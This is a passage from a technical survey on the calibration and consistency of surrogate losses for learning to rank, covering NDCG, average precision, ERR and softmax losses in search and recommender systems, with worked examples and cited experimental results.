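Even perfect optimisation guarantees only that the regret is at most one half. The worst case is close to an input where two labels each have probability ½, a third never occurs, and a tie-break could select the third. With probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the regret can't exceed 0.1.

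Struminsky and colleagues study a quadratic surrogate, which trains the score of each possible prediction to match the negative of its task loss. The surrogate is consistent if the scores can vary freely enough. But when there are very many possible predictions, a learner may have to restrict the scores, for example by forcing some to be equal. For this case, they prove a lower bound on H(ε) that is zero up to some threshold and then grows quadratically.

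One of their examples has labels at the leaves of a tree, with the distance between two leaves as the task loss. Suppose 10,000 species belong to 100 equally large genera, and the learner gives all species in a genus the same score. It can't tell these species apart, so η is the largest distance within a genus. In return, the guarantee above η is stronger. The coefficient of ε² in their bound is at most 1/(4b), where b is the number of groups with separate scores. This limit is 1/400 for genera and 1/40,000 for species. The number of training steps that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the calibration function, so a learner that only needs to find the right genus may need far fewer steps with the inconsistent surrogate.

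These guarantees are for the worst case over all label probabilities, so they can be very pessimistic for a particular problem. For example, the Crammer–Singer loss has η = ½, but minimising it still gives zero error whenever the class of scorers contains a perfect one and allows rescaling.

### How many scores consistency requires

Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, measure the difficulty of achieving consistency by the number of scores a learner must produce for each input. They define the *convex calibration dimension* of a task loss as the smallest number d for which some convex surrogate on d scores is calibrated.

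This number depends heavily on the task loss, even when the labels are the same. For star ratings with the absolute difference as the loss, one score s is enough, because the expected value of |s − y| is smallest at the median rating, which is also the best prediction. For the zero-one loss on n labels, n − 1 scores are needed, because a surrogate must be able to identify the most likely label however small its lead. If the program may abstain with a loss of ½, about log₂ n scores are enough. With 1,000 labels, that means 10 scores instead of 999. Each label is then written as ten binary digits, and the surrogate is the Lovász hinge for a task loss that equals 1 if any digit is wrong.

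Having enough scores does not guarantee consistency. The Crammer–Singer loss and cross-entropy both use one score per label, but only cross-entropy is calibrated for the zero-one loss.

For structured outputs, the dimension can be impractically large. A segmentation of 20 pixels has 2²⁰ labellings, so a consistent convex surrogate for getting the whole image exactly right needs 1,048,575 scores, whereas the Lovász hinge uses 20. If the task loss is the number of wrong pixels, 20 scores are also enough for a consistent surrogate, so the large dimension comes from judging the pixels jointly and not from the number of labellings alone. Ranking falls between the two cases. Ramaswamy and Agarwal prove that, for two common ranking losses, the dimension grows at least as fast as the square of the number of documents, while search engines usually learn one score per document and sort by it.

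## Search ranking: convex bounds on average precision and NDCG

A search engine sorts documents by score, and the target is a measure of the sorted list's quality. A consistent convex surrogate exists for some such measures but not for others.

### Ranking metrics

*Discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) gives a document with rating y a gain of 2^y − 1, multiplies it by a discount that depends on the document's rank r, usually 1/log₂(1 + r), and sums the results. The first three discounts are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. *NDCG*, the normalised version, divides the DCG by the highest DCG that any order of the same documents could reach, so the best order scores 1.

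*Average precision* (AP) requires ratings of 0 or 1. For each relevant document, it computes the fraction of documents from the top of the list down to that one that are relevant, then averages these fractions. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over queries.

*Expected reciprocal rank* (ERR) assumes a user who reads from the top and stops at the first satisfying document. It is the expected value of 1/rank at the stopping point, counted as zero when the user never stops. With ratings of 0 and 1, the standard formula gives a relevant document a probability of ½ of satisfying the user and an irrelevant one a probability of 0.

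Suppose two of three documents are relevant.

| Ranks of the relevant documents | NDCG | AP | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

In the second row, NDCG is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63), AP is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, and ERR is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ × ⅓. The last term in ERR accounts for the case where the first document does not satisfy the user but the third does.

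A fourth metric, *pairwise disagreement*, counts the pairs of documents that the ranking puts in the opposite order to the stated preference.

### The essential loss

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Ranking Measures and Loss Functions in Learning to Rank*, tried to justify four surrogates that ranking programs already used. Three are pairwise. They apply a margin loss φ to the difference in scores between every two documents with different ratings. Ranking SVM uses the hinge loss, RankBoost the exponential loss and RankNet the logistic loss. The fourth, ListMLE, is listwise. It treats a ranking as a series of random choices from the documents that remain, with probabilities proportional to e^score, and maximises the probability of a correct order.

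Chen and colleagues link these losses to NDCG and MAP through an intermediate quantity, the *essential loss*:

1. List every order of the documents that is consistent with the ratings, meaning that no document comes before a higher-rated one.
2. Take one such order and go through it from the top. At each step, check whether the next document has a higher score than all the documents after it. If not, count an error. Then remove the document and continue.
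3. Multiply each error by a weight for its step, and add up the results.
4. Take the lowest total over all the consistent orders.

Suppose documents A, B and C have ratings 2, 1 and 0 and scores 2, 3 and 1. The only order consistent with the ratings is A, B, C. The first step is an error, because B scores higher than A. Once A is removed, the second step is correct, because B scores higher than C.

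For NDCG, the weight of a step is the document's gain times the discount at its rank in the consistent order. If a step is correct, its document outscores every document after it in that order, so the scorer ranks it at least as high as the consistent order does, and its discounted gain is at least the step's weight. An incorrect step loses at most its weight in discounted gain. The essential loss divided by the best possible DCG is therefore at least 1 − NDCG.

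For MAP, every weight is 1, and with ratings of 0 and 1 the essential loss is the number of relevant documents ranked below the first irrelevant one. Precision is 1 at each relevant document above that irrelevant one, so the essential loss divided by the number of relevant documents is at least 1 − AP.

The common surrogates are upper bounds on the essential loss, up to a constant factor. If a step is an error, some lower-rated document scores higher than the correct one, so the loss on that pair is at least φ(0) = 1. (RankNet's logistic loss needs base 2 for this.) For ListMLE, an error means that the correct document had a probability below one half, so the loss at that step is above ln 2.

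In the example with A, B and C, 1 − NDCG is 0.20. The normalised essential loss is 3/3.63 = 0.83. The pairwise hinge loss is 2, all of it from the pair A and B. Multiplying this loss by the largest weight and normalising gives a bound of 1.65, which is more than eight times the target and exceeds the largest value the target can take.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the essential loss is zero exactly when the ranking is perfect. They conclude that, "as a result" of these bounds, minimising the surrogates will maximise the ranking measures.

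That conclusion holds when the ratings contain no noise and some scorer in the model class ranks every list perfectly. As with the Crammer–Singer loss, scaling up that scorer's outputs drives the pairwise losses to zero, so the bounds are tight at the optimum. In *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*, Cossock and Zhang (2008) say that pairwise learning works well when the ratings are deterministic, but warn that it may miss the best ranking when they are random.

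### Noisy relevance ratings

Judges often disagree about how relevant a document is. The bounds of Chen and colleagues hold for every possible set of ratings, so they also hold on average. But when no ranking is perfect for every judge, the essential loss can't be zero on average, and the result about perfect rankings doesn't determine which imperfect ranking the surrogate selects.

Suppose a query has three documents, U, V and W, which judges rate from 0 to 4. Every judge gives U a 4 and V a 1, while 40% of judges give W a 4 and the other 60% give it a 0. All the pairwise losses put U first. Ordering V and W is a binary classification problem in which V is rated higher 60% of the time, so the losses put V second. The expected NDCG of U, V, W is 0.971, but that of U, W, V is 0.995. The pairwise losses depend on how often V is rated higher than W, but not on the gains, which are 15 for W when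 it is rated higher and only 1 for V.

Chen and colleagues left statistical consistency to future work, and tested tightness instead. They multiplied the terms of the RankNet and ListMLE losses by weights based on gain and rank, which gives tighter bounds on 1 − NDCG, and trained on OHSUMED, a collection of medical search queries and documents. For NDCG@5, which counts only the top five documents, the results were:

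| Method | Original loss | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet | 0.4568 | 0.4868 |
| ListMLE | 0.4471 | 0.4588 |

The best of six other methods scored 0.4588. Chen and colleagues say the results seem to indicate that tighter bounds can improve rankings. But the weights also change which ranking minimises the loss. In the example with U, V and W, the expected weight is 0.6 × 0.63 = 0.38 for putting V above W and 0.4 × 15 = 6 for putting W above V, so the reweighted RankNet loss selects the right order. The improvement on OHSUMED could come from this effect rather than from tightness, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

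### No convex surrogate for average precision or ERR

Reweighting a convex loss helps with NDCG, but Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012) prove in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* that no convex surrogate is calibrated for average precision, expected reciprocal rank or pairwise disagreement. The theorem applies to any program that learns one score per document and sorts by it, breaking ties at random.

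Their example for ERR has three documents. With probability 1 − α, documents 1 and 2 are relevant and 3 is not. With probability α, only document 3 is relevant. The query could be "jaguar", which two of the same researchers use as an example in a later paper. Documents 1 and 2 would then be about the car and document 3 about the animal.

The position of the animal page determines the expected ERR:

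- last: 0.625(1 − α) + α/6
- middle: 0.583(1 − α) + α/4
- first: 0.333(1 − α) + α/2

The middle is better than last place when α is above 1/3, and better than first place when α is below 1/2. Between these values, the optimal rankings are (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1). A user who wants the animal then skips only one car page, and a user who wants the car probably doesn't need the second one.

Now suppose that some convex surrogate is calibrated for ERR.

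1. Add a tiny probability that only document 1 is relevant. The ranking 1, 3, 2 is now the only optimal one, so the surrogate's near-minimisers must produce it. The lowest surrogate loss available to each ranking changes continuously with the probabilities, so some scores that produce 1, 3, 2 are also near-minimisers for the original problem.
2. The same argument with document 2 shows that some scores that produce 2, 3, 1 are near-minimisers too.
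3. Take a score vector of each kind, such as (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and move along the straight line between them. At some point, here (0, 0, 0), documents 1 and 2 have equal scores. By convexity, the expected surrogate loss there is no higher than at the worse of the two ends, so this tie is also a near-minimiser.
4. When documents 1 and 2 tie, document 3 is above both, below both or level with both. Breaking the ties at random therefore puts it first or last at least some of the time, and neither is optimal.

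The tie has a near-minimal surrogate loss but a positive target regret, which contradicts calibration. At α = 0.4, the optimal rankings have an expected ERR of 0.450 and the best tie has 0.442, so the guaranteed loss in ERR is only about 0.008. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that convex losses do badly on typical queries.

The same example applies to the mean reciprocal rank, which uses the rank of the first relevant document. *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) cites the theorem for this metric. The middle position is the only optimal one under it for every α between 0 and 1/2.

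Average precision (AP) fails in the opposite way. At α = 5/13, expected AP is 0.744 whether the animal page goes first or last, but putting the page in the middle lowers it to 0.705. Moving the scores from one optimal arrangement to the other creates a near-optimal tie between the animal page and a car page, and breaking that tie can put the animal page in the middle.

Every convex upper bound on 1 − AP or 1 − ERR therefore has positive slack at the best rankings for some distribution of ratings. If the slack there were always zero, target regret could never exceed surrogate regret, and the surrogate would be calibrated. Calauzènes and colleagues point out that these bounds include SVMmap, a structured hinge loss designed specifically for average precision.

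### Pairwise disagreement

For pairwise disagreement, a few users might prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, while more than two-thirds say only that they prefer 3 to 1. Together, these preferences form a cycle. The two best rankings are 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2. No near-optimal tie is acceptable here either.

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, reach a similar conclusion from computational complexity. Finding the ranking with the lowest expected disagreement is NP-hard, whereas most convex functions are easy to minimise, so a consistent convex surrogate would imply P = NP. The argument from ties doesn't need to assume that P ≠ NP. Duchi and colleagues also show that the usual pairwise losses fail even in a low-noise setting with no cycles, where finding the best ranking is easy.

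Lan, Guo and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space*, object that this result depends on how one defines low noise, and that pairwise methods work very well in practice. They assume that if document i belongs above document j, then any set of ratings that puts i above j is at least as likely as the same set with the two ratings swapped. Under this assumption, the losses of Ranking SVM, RankBoost and RankNet are consistent with a weighted pairwise disagreement. The objection is fair, since nobody knows the true distribution of ratings, but it doesn't show that these losses maximise NDCG. In the example with U, V and W, the ranking U, V, W has the lowest plain pairwise disagreement, but U, W, V has the highest NDCG.

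### Why DCG has consistent convex surrogates

DCG avoids the theorem because each document contributes its own gain times a discount, regardless of which other documents surround it. The expected DCG of a ranking is therefore the sum of each document's expected gain times the discount at its rank. Cossock and Zhang prove the consequence by swapping two documents. If document i is above document j, exchanging them changes the expected DCG by

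(discount at the higher rank − discount at the lower rank) × (expected gain of j − expected gain of i).

The swap helps only if j has the larger expected gain, so sorting by expected gain is optimal. Two optimal rankings can differ only in the order of documents with equal expected gains (or at ranks with equal discounts), and a tie between such documents does no harm.

The same holds for NDCG if one first divides each gain by the best possible DCG for that set of ratings. This divisor varies with the ratings but not with the ranking. It can change the best order, though, as the "jaguar" query shows at α = 0.4:

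| Position of the animal page | ERR | AP | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.442 | 0.733 | 1.179 | 0.800 |
| Middle | 0.450 | 0.700 | 1.152 | 0.804 |
| First | 0.400 | 0.750 | 1.079 | 0.816 |

The expected gain is 0.6 for each car page and 0.4 for the animal page, so DCG puts the animal page last. NDCG divides the gain by 1.63 when both car pages are relevant, which reduces each car page's expected normalised gain to 0.37 and puts the animal page first.

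The simplest consistent surrogate is the squared error between each document's score and its gain, because the best score is then the expected gain. Cossock and Zhang prove that the DCG regret for a query is at most

√(2 × sum of squared discounts) × √(sum of squared errors in the expected gains).

With three documents, the first factor is 1.82. If the second is 0.1, the ranking loses at most 0.18 of DCG. A refined version of the bound requires accurate estimates only for the top documents, as long as the program doesn't overestimate the others enough to bring them near the top. Cossock and Zhang report that Yahoo's search engine used a variation of this method.

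A bound doesn't have to be tight at every optimal scorer. For gains of 3, 1 and 0, scores of 30, 20 and 10 give a perfect ranking with a very large squared error, but scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same ranking with no error. Chen and colleagues had considered regression bounds weaker than their own because the error can be so large even when the ranking is perfect. With noisy ratings, however, squared error is consistent with DCG, unlike the unweighted pairwise losses.

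Pairwise losses can also be consistent if they use the right weights. Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision*, propose

Σ_i g_i Σ_j φ(s_i − s_j),

where s_i is the score of document i and g_i is its gain, or its normalised gain for NDCG. It compares every document with every other one, instead of only those with lower ratings. Averaging over judges simply replaces g_i with its expected value, so the minimiser sorts by expected gain for suitable convex φ. In the example with U, V and W, the expected normalised gains of V and W are 0.05 and 0.24, so W correctly comes second.

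Buffoni and colleagues compared this loss with the usual pairwise loss, using linear scorers on 30,000 queries from a Yahoo ranking competition. The new loss raised NDCG from 0.8332 to 0.8374 and ERR from 0.4392 to 0.4472, although it isn't calibrated for ERR. On a smaller data set with 1,700 queries, the differences weren't significant. They then added two common heuristics to the usual loss, which practitioners had found by trial and error: weighting queries equally and weighting pairs by the difference in gain. With these, the usual loss reached an NDCG of 0.8376 on the Yahoo data, against 0.8370 for a comparably tuned consistent loss. Consistency therefore improved NDCG about as much as the heuristics did.

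*On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods* (Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang, 2011) found that several common listwise losses were inconsistent with NDCG, and that modifying them to be consistent improved rankings on real data. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (Pu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) derived squared losses that are consistent with DCG and faster to train than the softmax loss common in recommender systems.

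*A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) takes the existence of consistent surrogates as a sign that NDCG is a good measure for learning. Such surrogates make NDCG convenient for the learner, but they don't show that it reflects user satisfaction. DCG gives full credit for a second car page even if the first has already satisfied the user, an effect ERR is designed to account for.

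### Regression and local minima

The 2012 theorem left open whether a metric could have a consistent convex surrogate when regression fails for it. Calauzènes and Usunier (2020), in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility*, prove that none can, under mild conditions on what counts as a ranking metric. If any convex surrogate is calibrated, then so is the squared error between each document's score and some *utility*, a number that depends on the ratings. For DCG, the utility is the gain. In general, one can calculate it by summing the target loss over every ranking that puts the document first and negating the sum.

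They also show that regression works for a metric if and only if, for every distribution of ratings, swapping neighbouring documents can turn any optimal ranking into any other while keeping every intermediate ranking optimal. DCG meets this condition because the only swaps needed are between documents with equal expected gains. ERR fails it on the "jaguar" query because every swap of neighbours in the optimal ranking 1, 3, 2 moves the animal page out of the middle.

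Calauzènes and Usunier conclude that a sophisticated convex loss can't be justified by a better fit to the metric, because with unlimited data and free choice of scorer it is either inconsistent or no better than a suitable regression. It needs another justification, such as requiring less data.

A non-convex surrogate can be calibrated for any of these metrics. Calauzènes and Usunier study one that adds random noise to the scores and averages the target loss over the resulting rankings. But when regression fails for a metric, the metric itself has bad local optima for some distributions. In the AP column of the table, a program that starts with the animal page last has an AP of 0.733. Moving the page up one place lowers the AP to 0.700, and moving it up again raises it to 0.750, the best value. They prove that every calibrated surrogate that is bounded and has a bounded slope has similar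 bad local optima, for a set of distributions that is more than isolated exceptions.

They measured how common suboptimal local minima are by drawing random distributions of ratings. For ERR with eight documents, nearly 70% of the distributions had several local minima, and some had as many as 23. With four documents, about a quarter of the suboptimal minima were more than 10% of the way from the best value to the worst. These figures show that suboptimal minima are not rare in principle, but real ratings aren't uniformly random, so the figures don't show how often a search engine would encounter them.

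The best scorer can also be discontinuous. The best ranking for ERR is 1, 3, 2 if the first car page is slightly more likely to be relevant than the second, and 2, 3, 1 if the second is slightly more likely. A scorer that changes gradually across similar queries has to pass through a bad ranking between these two.

### Ways around the theorem

The failure for ERR depends on correlated ratings. Duchi and colleagues prove that if a query's document ratings are independent, sorting documents by their expected probability of satisfying the user is optimal, and convex surrogates that preserve this order are consistent. For "jaguar" the ratings are far from independent, because the animal page is relevant exactly when the car pages aren't.

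Another option is to learn more than one score per document. Ramaswamy, Agarwal and Tewari (2013), in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Low-Rank Loss Matrices*, construct calibrated convex surrogates of this kind for both MAP and pairwise disagreement. Ramaswamy and Agarwal proved a quadratic lower bound on the number of scores needed for either metric. The program must also turn these scores into a ranking, a step that Calauzènes and Usunier warn may be NP-hard.

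## Recommender systems: softmax loss as a bound on NDCG

A recommender system ranks a whole catalogue for each user and learns from records of what people clicked, bought or visited. Designers often judge it by NDCG, which has consistent convex surrogates. They often train it with the *softmax loss*, which is cross-entropy with one class per item. Some papers credit this loss's success to a bound. *Correct and Weight* (2026), for instance, describes the softmax loss as an upper bound on −log DCG, "ensuring" that optimising one is consistent with optimising the other. The loss is both an upper bound and consistent, but its consistency doesn't follow from the bound.

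### Deriving the bound

Suppose a user chose one item, with score s₊, from a catalogue in which item j has score s_j. The softmax gives each item a probability proportional to e^(s_j), and the loss is the negative logarithm of the chosen item's probability:

ℓ = −ln(e^(s₊) / Σ_j e^(s_j)) = ln Σ_j e^(s_j − s₊).

Let r be the chosen item's rank, with ties counted against it. For a single relevant item, NDCG is 1/log₂(1 + r).

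1. For every rank r ≥ 1, log₂(1 + r) ≤ r. Hence −ln NDCG = ln log₂(1 + r) ≤ ln r.
2. The rank r is the number of items with s_j ≥ s₊, including the chosen one. Each of them adds at least 1 to Σ_j e^(s_j − s₊), and the other items add something positive, so r is at most this sum.
3. Taking logarithms gives −ln NDCG ≤ ln r ≤ ℓ.

If the user chose m items, the average loss over those items is also an upper bound on −ln NDCG. The best possible DCG is at most m, so NDCG is at least the average of 1/r over the chosen items. By Jensen's inequality, −ln NDCG is then at most the average of ln r.

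Over many users, this bounds the average logarithm of NDCG, as Pu and colleagues state it in their 2025 paper on softmax approximations. The average logarithm and the average NDCG can favour different recommenders. Suppose one recommender ranks the chosen item first for half the users and 1,000th for the rest, while another always ranks it fifth. The first has the higher average NDCG, 0.55 against 0.39, but the second has the lower average −ln NDCG, 0.95 against 1.15.

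For a single query, the ranking with the highest average NDCG can also differ from the one with the lowest average −ln NDCG. In the "jaguar" example, suppose the animal page is the relevant one with probability 0.3, and the two car pages are the relevant ones otherwise. Average NDCG is highest with the animal page last (0.850, against 0.833 in the middle), but average −ln NDCG is lowest with it in the middle (0.197, against 0.208 in last place). Minimising the softmax loss puts the animal page last, which maximises average NDCG but does not minimise average −ln NDCG, the quantity that the loss bounds.

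### Temperature and slack

The slack depends heavily on the scale of the scores. If one relevant item scores 1 and 100 others score 0, the ranking is perfect, so −ln NDCG is zero, but the loss is ln(1 + 100e^(−1)) ≈ 3.63. Practitioners usually divide the scores by a *temperature* τ before applying the softmax. With τ = 0.1, the loss for the same ranking is ln(1 + 100e^(−10)) ≈ 0.005.

A lower temperature also loosens the bound when the ranking is wrong. If one of the 100 other items scores 1.5, the chosen item comes second and −ln NDCG is 0.46. The loss is then 3.67 at a temperature of 1 and 5.01 at 0.1.

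Many recommenders score items by cosine similarity, which has a fixed range, so the temperature alone sets the scale. In *PSL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) halve the similarity so that two scores differ by at most 1. They describe a temperature of 0.2 as typically optimal, though the best values were usually a little lower. One of their data sets, Gowalla, records check-ins at 40,988 places. At a temperature of 0.2, the loss over the full catalogue is at least ln(1 + 40,987e^(−5)) ≈ 5.62 for every scorer. For one chosen place, −ln NDCG is at most 2.73, even if the place is ranked last, so the bound gives no information about ranking quality at that temperature. At 0.1 the lowest possible loss is 1.05, which is below 2.73.

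### Uncertain choices

Suppose a user picks item A with probability 0.6 and item B with probability 0.4. The expected softmax loss is smallest when the softmax probabilities equal the true ones, where it is 0.673, the entropy of the choice. The best ranking puts A first, for an average −ln NDCG of 0.4 × ln log₂ 3 ≈ 0.184. The gap between the two minimum values is 0.489, and changing the softmax temperature cannot reduce it, because the minimum loss is already taken over scores of any scale.

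Putting B first would raise the average −ln NDCG by only 0.092, less than a fifth of the slack, so the slack inequality doesn't guarantee the right order. Minimising the loss gives the right order anyway. At the minimum, as with any cross-entropy, an item chosen with probability p has a score of τ·ln p plus a constant, so sorting items by score sorts them by probability. That order maximises expected NDCG when each user chooses one item. If users choose several items and the loss is summed over them, the same argument gives the best order for DCG.

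The loss is consistent because of this order preservation. The bound alone would not guarantee consistency, because the three steps above also bound the negative logarithm of the reciprocal rank, a metric for which no convex surrogate is calibrated.

A loss can also be consistent without being an upper bound. In their 2025 paper, Pu and colleagues expand the softmax loss as a Taylor series to obtain losses with only linear and quadratic terms. As *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* writes the expansion, the loss for a catalogue of C items is

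ln C − s₊ + (mean of the scores) + ½ × (variance of the scores).

If the relevant item scores 10 and 100 others score 0, this loss is about −4.8, well below −ln NDCG, which is zero. But at the minimum, each item's score is C·p plus a constant. This again increases with p, so the loss is consistent with DCG.

### Low-dimensional item vectors

The argument about order assumes that the learner can set every item's score separately for each user. Most recommenders can't, because they learn one vector for each user and one for each item, often with 64 numbers, and calculate the score as the dot product of the two. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) explains that, in a closely related task, the scores of all the items lie in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as the vectors, however flexible the network that produces the first of the two vectors.

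Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) prove in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* that the dimension of the vectors limits how many rankings such a model can express. With two numbers per vector, the user vectors that give two items equal scores lie on a line through the origin. Ten items give at most 45 such lines, which divide the plane into at most 90 sectors, so the model can produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible strict rankings. They also find that low dimensions contribute to popularity bias by pushing popular and niche items further apart in the rankings.

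Under this restriction, minimising the softmax loss can produce the wrong order. Suppose each user and item vector is a single number, and other users' choices have fixed the items at A = 1, B = 0 and C = −5. A new user picks A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. If the user's number is w, the scores are w, 0 and −5w. A positive w ranks the items A, B, C, with an expected NDCG of 0.8, while a negative w ranks them C, B, A, with an expected NDCG of 0.7. The expected softmax loss is lowest at a negative w, so minimising it gives the worse ranking.

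The slope of the expected loss at w = 0 is the unweighted average of the item numbers minus their average over the user's choices, −1.33 − (−1.40) = 0.07. Since this slope is positive and the loss is convex in w, the minimum lies at a negative w, and the user gets the worse ranking. Item C has the same effect as the distant group did for linear classifiers. A real recommender also learns its item vectors and has many more dimensions, so such clear reversals are probably uncommon, but the consistency proof no longer rules them out.

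### Do tighter bounds rank better?

In *PSL*, Yang and colleagues tried to improve the softmax loss by tightening its bound. The chosen item's rank is the number of items that score at least as high as it does, so item j, with score difference d = s_j − s₊, should contribute 1 to the sum if d ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The softmax loss uses e^(d/τ) instead. Their best-performing variant mostly uses (1 + d)^(1/τ), which lies between the correct contribution and the softmax one for every d from −1 to 1. At d = 1 and τ = 0.2, the contribution falls from 148 to 32.

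They tested three such variants on Gowalla and on Amazon data for books, electronics and films. The scoring models were matrix factorisation, which uses plain user and item vectors; LightGCN, which also uses the graph of who chose what; and XSimGCL, which adds contrastive training to a graph model of this kind. Across the twelve combinations of dataset and model, the gains in NDCG@20 over the softmax loss ranged from 1.1% to 3.4%. The gain exceeded 10% when training often treated chosen items as unchosen.

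The larger gain with noisy data suggests another explanation, which is that the tighter loss is less sensitive to high-scoring items that a user didn't choose but may never have seen. Under the softmax loss at τ = 0.2, an unchosen item that scores 1 above the chosen one gets 148 times the gradient weight of an unchosen item that ties with the chosen one. Under the tighter loss, the factor is 16. Meanwhile, the bound barely improves where choices are uncertain. For the user who picks A 60% of the time, the lowest loss falls only from 0.673 to 0.661.

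Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Cross-Entropy Loss*, varied the tightness of the bound more directly. They trained SASRec, which predicts a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones, and dropped from the softmax sum every item that scored more than η|s₊| below the chosen item. The resulting loss is an upper bound for every η ≥ 0 and is tightest at η = 0. SASRec's NDCG@10 was worst near η = 0 and best at about 0.7, where it was slightly higher than with the full softmax loss.

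The tightest version fails because an example's loss drops to zero as soon as the chosen item ranks first, and the example then stops contributing to training. Xu and colleagues also suspect that the model overfits because it sees few competing items. They attribute the small gain at 0.7 to tightness, but it could also come from ignoring items that are already far below the chosen one, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

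With large catalogues, programs usually compare the chosen item with a random sample of the others, and the sampled loss may then fall below −ln NDCG. Di Teodoro, Siciliano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Recommendation Losses under Negative Sampling*, compare three losses on this point:

- binary cross-entropy (BCE), which treats each item as a separate yes-or-no question
- Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which applies the logistic loss to each pair of a chosen and an unchosen item
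- the sampled softmax loss

They prove that, in a worst case with s₊ ≥ 0, BCE is the most likely to stay above −ln NDCG, followed by BPR, and they call BCE the tightest bound. "Tightest" seems the wrong word, because on the same sample BPR is never smaller than the softmax loss, and BCE is never smaller than BPR when s₊ ≥ 0. A larger loss exceeds −ln NDCG more often, but it is a looser bound when it does. With 100 sampled items, BCE started more slowly than the other two on MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, and overtook them late in training. If the theory explains this result at all, it does so by favouring the loosest of the three bounds.

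### A better-matched target

BPR is a surrogate for a different metric, the *AUC*, which is the probability that a chosen item outscores an unchosen one. In *Beyond Surrogates*, Pu and colleagues study how large the regret on one metric can be given the regret on another. If the only relevant item comes second among 1,001, the AUC is 0.999 but NDCG is 0.63, so an AUC regret of 0.001 allows an NDCG regret of 0.37, which is 369 times as large. This ratio grows in proportion to the catalogue, reaching about 36,900 with 100,000 other items. In the reverse direction, their bound limits AUC regret to about 69 times NDCG regret with 1,000 other items and only about 190 times with 100,000.

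Their experiment on MovieLens-1M agrees with this, though the differences are small and come from one data set. BPR had an AUC of 0.9212 and an NDCG@10 of 0.2349. ListNet, a listwise loss built on the softmax, had a slightly lower AUC (0.9207) but a higher NDCG@10 (0.2434). BCE was worst on both metrics (0.9047 and 0.2140), so its late lead in Di Teodoro and colleagues' experiments doesn't seem to be general.

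Recommenders usually show only a short list, and NDCG@K ignores everything below rank K. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Top-K Barrier*, designed a loss called SL@K for this metric. For each user, they estimate the score of the K-th ranked item and use it as a threshold. They multiply each chosen item's softmax loss by a weight that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as the item's score passes the threshold. The table gives their NDCG@20 results for matrix factorisation.

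| Data set | Items | BPR | Softmax | PSL | SL@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1,200 | 0.1234 | 0.1261 | 0.1268 | 0.1390 |
| Electronic | 8,360 | 0.0527 | 0.0529 | 0.0541 | 0.0590 |
| Gowalla | 40,988 | 0.1111 | 0.1624 | 0.1647 | 0.1709 |
| Book | 115,172 | 0.0453 | 0.1210 | 0.1227 | 0.1269 |

The softmax loss barely beats BPR on the two small catalogues, but its NDCG is 46% higher on Gowalla and 167% higher on Book. One would expect this if AUC becomes a worse stand-in for NDCG as catalogues grow. The gap also depends on the scoring model. With XSimGCL, the two losses tie on Gowalla and the difference on Book falls to 33%.

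SL@20 beat the best of eight other losses by an average of 6.03% across the four data sets, three scoring models, and both NDCG@20 and Recall@20 (the share of a user's relevant items that reach the top 20). Yang and colleagues attribute this to the closer match with NDCG@K, but their test of different cut-offs gives that explanation only limited support. On Health, NDCG@5 was 0.1080 after training with SL@5, 0.1071 with SL@100, and 0.0922 with the plain softmax loss. Matching the cut-off exactly therefore accounts for about 6% of SL@5's gain over the softmax loss. Emphasising the top of the list in general may account for more, but the weights also reduce the influence of chosen items that the model scores low, such as accidental clicks. When the researchers added false choices to the training data, the advantage over the softmax loss grew to as much as 24%.

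The bound is an even less likely explanation. SL@K is an upper bound on −ln DCG@K only for users with at least two chosen items in the top K. With one such item, the theorem bounds only half of −ln DCG@K. With none, DCG@K is zero, so −ln DCG@K is infinite and no finite loss can bound it. On Electronic, only 53% of users had at least two chosen items in the top 20 after five passes over the data, though 96% did after twenty.

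NDCG@K may be a poor match for what a designer wants. *Talos* (2026) reports that NDCG deviates by 20.5% on average from top-K accuracy, which ignores the order within the top K. For NDCG@K, the average deviation is still 20.0%.

### Easier optimisation

A loss can match the metric closely and still train badly. SONG@K also targets NDCG@K and has a convergence guarantee, but with matrix factorisation on the Health dataset its NDCG@20 was 0.0650, about half that of BPR. Yang and colleagues found that 5% of the training examples supplied over 90% of its gradient, compared with less than 15% for SL@K.

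*Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* compares the softmax loss with Sparsemax, Entmax and Rankmax, which can give low-scoring items a probability of exactly zero. All four losses are consistent with DCG when the scores can vary freely, so the comparison holds consistency fixed. The table gives each loss's best NDCG@20 on MovieLens-1M across three learning rates, with 64-dimensional item vectors.

| Loss | Matrix factorisation | SASRec | LightGCN |
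|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.266 | 0.165 | 0.228 |
| Sparsemax | 0.254 | 0.149 | 0.170 |
| Entmax | 0.264 | 0.097 | 0.121 |
| Rankmax | 0.285 | 0.179 | 0.121 |

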